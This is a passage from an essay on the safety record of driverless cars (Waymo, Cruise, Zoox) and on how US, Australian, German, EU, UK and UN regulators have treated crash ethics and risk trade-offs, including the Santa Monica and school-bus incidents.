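Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because it thinks it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. But its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, unless it was unable to obtain a police report. If human drivers would have had six fatal crashes and Waymo were just as safe, the chance of it having no more than one would be about 2 per cent, no more than two 6 per cent, and no more than three 15 per cent. These figures may make Waymo look safer than it is, since more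 of the human driving was probably on faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but it is much weaker than the evidence on injuries. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can include only the dangers its designers thought of.

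Another death occurred in Dallas in August, after the June cut-off and outside the five areas. A car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

### Other companies, and other roads

Neither Tesla nor Zoox publishes the mileage needed to calculate a comparable crash rate for its driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported, most likely including some with a safety driver, but without the mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether ten is high or low.

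The researchers had more material on Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 such crashes, nearly all in 2023. They thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause of 22 per cent of these, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. These shares don't show which company was safer, because a company's share also rises if other drivers hit its cars less often.

Waymo's safety record is not evidence about its competitors' cars, because each company writes its own software, chooses its own sensors and roads, and trains its own remote staff. A regulator who licensed every driverless car based on Waymo's figures would be guessing whether the others were safe.

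Even Waymo's record shows only so much, because the comparison leaves out freeways, where some of the company's worst recent failures have taken place. Its good record on city streets did not predict these failures. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times and that the company recalled them in November without a final remedy.

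### The woman whom Cruise's car dragged

A crash rate counts an injury the same way however the car behaves afterwards. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which also hit her. Few people would have blamed the Cruise car for that, but Teoh and colleagues write that it probably injured her further by dragging her. The statistics record one serious crash, as they would have if the car had stayed where it stopped.

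In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. This matters for all the evidence on driverless cars, because both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study rely on reports that the companies write themselves. A company would find it hard to leave out an entire injury crash when police, hospitals and bystanders know about it, but much easier to leave out what the car did wrong, as Cruise did with the dragging.

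### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and hurried from behind a large SUV across the road in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

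Waymo, quoted in EVMagz, says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that by the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car probably spared her a worse injury. But this comparison is about how quickly the car reacted once the girl appeared. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the time of day, the other children and the double-parked vehicles.

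The car might not have hit her if it had been going slightly slower. Forty feet before the point of impact, it had left a zone with a 15 mph limit. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes slightly more distance than stopping from 15 (253 against 225 in the same units). By this rough calculation, if the car had still been doing 15 mph and had reacted as fast and braked as hard, it would have stopped before it reached her. The law allowed it to go faster, and most human drivers might well have done so. Whether it should have is an everyday trade-off between time and risk, which a company can explain in advance.

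The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its findings so far are preliminary.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car out of the way by driving it past the bus.

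Waymo's remedy was to change the priorities in its software, so that getting out of the way no longer outranked staying stopped for a school bus. The software had ranked them in the wrong order for about two months, in up to 3,067 cars, although nobody at Waymo had decided that a bus's progress mattered more than the children getting off it. Someone with no knowledge of moral philosophy might have found the fault by asking the company what its cars do when these two rules conflict.

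Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, then wrote to ask Waymo whether it had.

Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so a comparison with human drivers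 might not be as unfavourable to Waymo as the headlines suggest. But none of the official documents gives the rate at which Waymos or human drivers pass school buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

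These failures do not affect the injury statistics, because nobody was hit, but a car that passes a school bus a hundred times without harm may still be taking a serious risk each time. The failures also weaken the claim that a company can easily correct a bad policy after release. Waymo installed its first correction within weeks, but a year later regulators still doubted that it had worked.

### Has a car ever had to choose between victims?

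None of the official findings on these cases describes a car that had to choose whom to hit. In Santa Monica, the car braked in its lane for the only person in front of it. The Cruise car erred by moving at all after the impact.

The same is true of most of Waymo's other reported crashes. Futurism's *Wreck Less*, drawing on a review in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, counts 45 crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025. In 24 of them the Waymo was stationary, so it had no choice to make between people, and in another seven someone hit it from behind.

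Later reports are similar. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash with*. The Machine Record also reproduces a report from Los Angeles that September, in which an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and ran head-on into a Waymo that was slowing down to let it pass.

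This supports the view that trolley cases are very rare on the roads, but it can't establish how rare. Even if none of the 45 crashes involved a choice of victim, the true share could be as high as 6 per cent, so these crashes can't confirm the guess of 1 per cent used earlier to estimate the harm from delay. The reports also describe what the car did, but not the manoeuvres its software rejected. A car that braked in its lane when it could have swerved towards somebody else would look like any other car that braked, and only the company's logs would show the difference.

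## What governments have required before release

The United States briefly asked companies to explain, before release, what their cars would do in an unavoidable collision. In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA listed ethical considerations among 15 topics for a safety assessment. According to the White House (2016), the government asked carmakers to sign the assessment to certify that their vehicles were ready for public roads.

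The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AV Policy* named safety, mobility and legality as aims that can conflict, for instance when a double-parked vehicle blocks a lane and the car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. This is broader than a summary in the policy, which describes the ethics topic as how cars deal with "conflict dilemmas on the road" and sounds like trolley cases. The policy also noted that a program may contain an ethical rule that nobody intended. NHTSA wanted makers to settle such conflicts "consciously and intentionally", to develop their algorithms openly with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users, and to reach results that were "broadly acceptable".

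That is close to a public justification of risk trade-offs, and it covered everyday driving as well as crashes. It did not favour any ethical theory. But it was only guidance, so a company could have ignored it.

### How the United States and Australia left ethics out

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* replaced the earlier policy in September 2017 and kept 12 of its 15 topics. It dropped ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification, according to OMB.report's page on the related paperwork. In an endnote, the department still calls ethics and privacy important for companies to deliberate about. It describes the guidance as entirely voluntary, "with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

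NHTSA dropped ethics from its new guidance because there was no consensus on acceptable ethical decision-making and no metric for evaluating it. That would have been a good reason not to prescribe a rule for unavoidable collisions, but in its 2016 policy NHTSA had asked companies to make their decisions deliberately and openly, which they can do without a consensus. The agency also concedes in the new guidance that no single standard exists for measuring how a company handles the 12 remaining topics, so the lack of a metric was not unique to ethics.

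Under federal law, the maker certifies that a new car meets the federal safety standards and does not need approval for its design. NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect. States such as California also require their own permits.

Australia's National Transport Commission also left ethics out of its proposed safety criteria. It had considered including ethics, and it explained its decision more fully. Its *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018) recommended that companies certify how they manage risk under 11 criteria before supplying a driverless car. The criteria include the operational design domain, traffic law, emergency services and cybersecurity. Companies would also have to record data, maintain a corporate presence in Australia, and show that they had enough money and insurance to meet claims.

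The commission argued mainly that its other criteria already covered most of what an ethics criterion would. One requires the car to cope with foreseeable and unusual conditions and to behave safely around vulnerable road users. Another requires the company to put safety ahead of strict obedience to traffic law where necessary. A separate ethics criterion might therefore overlap with these or contradict them "without achieving additional safety benefits". The commission also relied on a paper by two Swedish academics, who argued that a car that takes account of the limits of its own abilities can adjust its speed and distance so that dangerous surprises are acceptably rare. For the few remaining cases, the commission cited a German ethics commission's view that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another.

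Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, objected that ethics is part of the concept of safety, since anyone who calls a car safe has decided how much harm is acceptable. They pointed out that putting human life first, limiting harm and ignoring age and sex are all ethical directives, and they wanted companies to acknowledge such decisions openly. They also warned that protecting the most vulnerable person in a crash may put the car's own passengers at greater risk, and that somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

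The commission was right that its criteria already contained ethics, because ranking safety above legality settles one of the conflicts that NHTSA had called ethical in 2016. But this supports Sparrow and Howard's point, which weakens the commission's reply. The commission also said that the criteria would reduce the number and severity of crashes without any need to put one road user ahead of another. That isn't true of a car choosing how much room to give a cyclist when there is oncoming traffic.

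The Motorcycle Council of New South Wales objected on more practical grounds, saying the safety criteria would cover the ethical issues only if companies tested their cars as rigorously with motorcyclists as with everyone else. Suppose a company tests 1,000 encounters with cars and 50 with motorcycles, and its software makes no mistakes. The company can be 95 per cent confident that the software fails in no more than about 0.3 per cent of encounters with cars and about 6 per cent of those with motorcycles. If it released the car on this evidence, it would accept much more uncertainty about motorcyclists' safety than about drivers', and none of the 11 criteria explicitly requires it to say why.

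Steven Shladover, an American researcher, doubted that cars would gain the abilities the Swedish paper assumed. The commission said it would reconsider an ethics criterion if a clearer international consensus emerged.

### Germany's limits on what a car may weigh

The German ethics commission drew up 20 rules for the transport ministry in 2017. It held that the state should license driverless cars only if they promise a positive risk balance. It accepted that cars might still face a dilemma between one life and another, and thought that no general program could resolve this beyond ethical doubt. It still required cars to damage property rather than injure people, and barred them from choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. The Australian commission relied on the German commission's doubts about dilemmas to leave ethics out, although the German requirements show that some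 rules for a crash are possible.

*AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines for the car industry, quotes the German commission's view that driverless systems "need official licensing and monitoring". It adds that no policy can maximise everybody's rights at once, and that lawmakers should consult others and then decide which rights take priority.

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e of the act turned some of the commission's rules into technical conditions.

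| Ethics commission, 2017 | Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent accidents and reduce harm | The car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage |
| Accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people | The system must consider the importance of what is at risk, with human life first |
| Make no distinction by personal features | If lives are at risk whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics |
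| License the cars only with a positive risk balance | Not among these conditions |
| Do not offset victims against one another or sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk | Not among these conditions |
| Publish guidance on how cars are programmed and have an independent body review it | Not among these conditions |

The act therefore requires part of a rule for unavoidable harm, but it leaves open whether a car should swerve into one person to save five, because the number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic. The commission forbade offsetting victims against one another but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. One can reconcile these positions by distinguishing a policy that lowers everybody's risk in advance from a decision to sacrifice a particular person, but a car that swerves into the one person follows such a policy and also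 sacrifices that person.

The German act is more definite about NHTSA's example of the double-parked vehicle. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself in a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The Australian criteria would let the software put safety ahead of the rule. The German procedure keeps a person responsible for the decision, but it depends on having enough supervisors. A shortage of remote staff left Waymo's cars stranded during the San Francisco power cut.

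### The European rule on passengers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a very similar ban. It governs type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle's design before the maker can sell cars built to it. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The car also may not put its passengers' lives ahead of those of people outside it. In 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation to add requirements for automated valet parking, and kept approval subject to the annex that contains these two limits.

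The rule on passengers would forbid saving the people in the car first, the policy a Mercedes representative described in 2016. The rule on personal characteristics would forbid the age-based ranking that Evans and colleagues gave as an example. But many policies would still be legal. A car could brake in its lane or save the greater number. It could also favour pedestrians over people in cars, since being on foot probably does not count as a personal characteristic. The regulation excludes a few policies that most people find objectionable and leaves the maker to choose among the rest.

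A tester can easily check a hand-written program for a variable called "age", but a neural network may learn to treat people differently without being programmed to. A tester could run pairs of simulated crashes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is a child or an adult, and see whether the car responds differently. Some differences would still be hard to judge, because a car might brake earlier for a child only because children are more likely to run into the road. Braking earlier for that reason is good driving, and the ban doesn't cover it, because the ban applies only when lives are already at risk whatever the car does.

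For safety in general, the regulation relies on evidence from the maker and an assessment by the approval authority. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a target for all risks combined. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about 30 per cent of the American rate in 2025. The target is a hundred times less strict than the one Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected society to demand, but no company could confirm by test driving alone that its cars met it. Waymo's 271 million miles would be about nine million hours at 30 mph, and a fleet that only just met the target would on average have caused about one death in that time.

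In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more risk from driverless cars than from conventional ones. A combined target does not include this requirement, which would address cyclists' objection to a fleet that reduces total deaths but puts them at greater risk. The group also thought that cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to protect them equally.

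The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considered the car's behaviour in such a crash ethical if it followed from how the car distributed risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and treating types of road user equally. This standard is useful because it covers the speed at which a car passes parked vehicles as well as what it does when a child runs out. But it is much harder to enforce than a ban on weighing people by age, because an authority would have to decide how much inequality of risk to allow.

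### The careful and competent driver

RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, notes that section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", the standard Britain already applies to people, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these cars.

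The first aim is stricter than a positive risk balance, because the average driver's record includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The standard comes from the law on careless driving, under which a driver is careless if they drive worse than a competent and careful driver would. Britain has thus adopted a form of the duty-of-care argument as a condition of approval.

Courts are familiar with that standard, but it leaves open the same questions as the rest of traffic law, such as how much room to give a cyclist and whom to spare when the brakes fail. The second aim concerns road safety as a whole, so it doesn't settle who should bear the remaining risk either.

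The statement of principles could fill some of these gaps. The act requires the transport secretary to consult groups representing industry, road users and road safety, which makes the statement something like the political compromise Himmelreich wants. The government called for evidence on what the statement should contain in 2025 and planned to have the whole act in operation in the second half of 2027. It also planned to permit small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, before the rest of the system was ready.

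The United Nations has chosen a similar standard. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by Connected Automated Driving, a European information service, reports that a working party approved draft rules in January whose central principle is that a driverless car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets common vehicle standards, adopted the rules on 24 June (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). Makers need an audited system for managing safety and must show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News, 2026).

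According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a maker has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor and report on the cars after release. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft regulation set no numerical limits on performance. The draft did require a car to reduce the severity of a collision it could not avoid.

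The aim of reducing severity doesn't always identify the right manoeuvre on technical grounds alone. In Evans and colleagues' example of the child, the wall and the oncoming car, the choice that minimised total harm depended on whether the programmer counted vehicles or people. The absence of numerical limits also leaves room for judgement, so one authority might accept a following distance that another considers unreasonable, and both could say they had applied the UN standard.

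The UN rules have two versions, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that accept No. 26 still have to put it into effect through their own laws. The United States is one of them, and NHTSA asked for public comments in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). No. 185 belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's view of reasonable risk could affect roads abroad. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

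### What the rules demand of a maker

| Text | Legal force | Most relevant moral content | Kind of moral basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US policy, 2016 | Voluntary | Decide conflicts deliberately and openly, with results that are broadly acceptable | Public justification |
| US guidance, 2017 | Voluntary | An endnote calling ethics important | None |
| Australian recommendation, 2018 | Proposed self-certification | Safety before strict obedience to traffic law | None stated separately |
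| German Road Traffic Act, 2021 | Condition of approval | Life before property; no weighing by personal characteristics | Partial rule for unavoidable harm |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Condition of approval | No weighing by personal characteristics; no subordinating people outside to passengers | Partial rule for unavoidable harm |
| British act, 2024 | Basis for approval | As safe as a careful and competent driver | Existing duty of care |
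| UN rules, 2026 | Binding where countries apply them | As safe as a competent and careful driver; reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions | Existing duty of care |

No regulator in the table asks a maker to adopt or defend an ethical theory. But Germany and the European Union found a few moral limits clear enough to enforce alongside safety tests. They chose limits that philosophers with different theories could accept and that fit the constitutional protection of equality and dignity. NHTSA and the Australian commission left ethics out, citing a lack of consensus. That argument is now weaker, at least for personal characteristics, because the same ban on weighing them has applied across the EU since 2022. This is much more agreement than existed when the two bodies made their decisions.

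Regulators have done much less about the everyday distribution of risk. Only the American policy of 2016 directly asked makers to develop their trade-offs in the open, and it lasted a year. A safety case submitted for approval may show officials the relevant settings, but it does not let a cyclist find out how much room the cars will give her. The German commission's request for public guidance on programming would have come closer to giving the public this information, but parliament did not make it a condition in section 1e.

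### Cars released before the rules

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, almost six years before the UN adopted its rules. China also allowed commercial services while its national rules were incomplete. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the country's industry ministry was still drafting mandatory standards for automated driving in June 2026. By then, Baidu's robotaxis had been carrying paying passengers for years. Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026) counts more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities, in countries such as the United States and China.

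Germany legislated early, but in September 2026 it still had mostly tests and pilot projects. Kizilirmak attributes the slow start to a step-by-step approval system that puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. A commercial service needs approval for the vehicle, approval for its operating area, registration for road use and a passenger transport licence. His account suggests that moral conditions did not cause the delay. The ban on weighing people by personal characteristics is one clause among many, and a company whose cars can't reliably tell a person's age should have little trouble complying with it. Companies may also have preferred to start in their home countries.

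The American approach produced most of the evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers, because it let Waymo drive hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. But the public learned about some of the cars' weaknesses, such as their behaviour around school buses, only after release. Waymo hopes to open a commercial service in Munich towards the end of 2027. It will first have to satisfy a German or European authority that its software does not choose between people by age or sex. No US federal rule required it to show this before it carried passengers in Phoenix.
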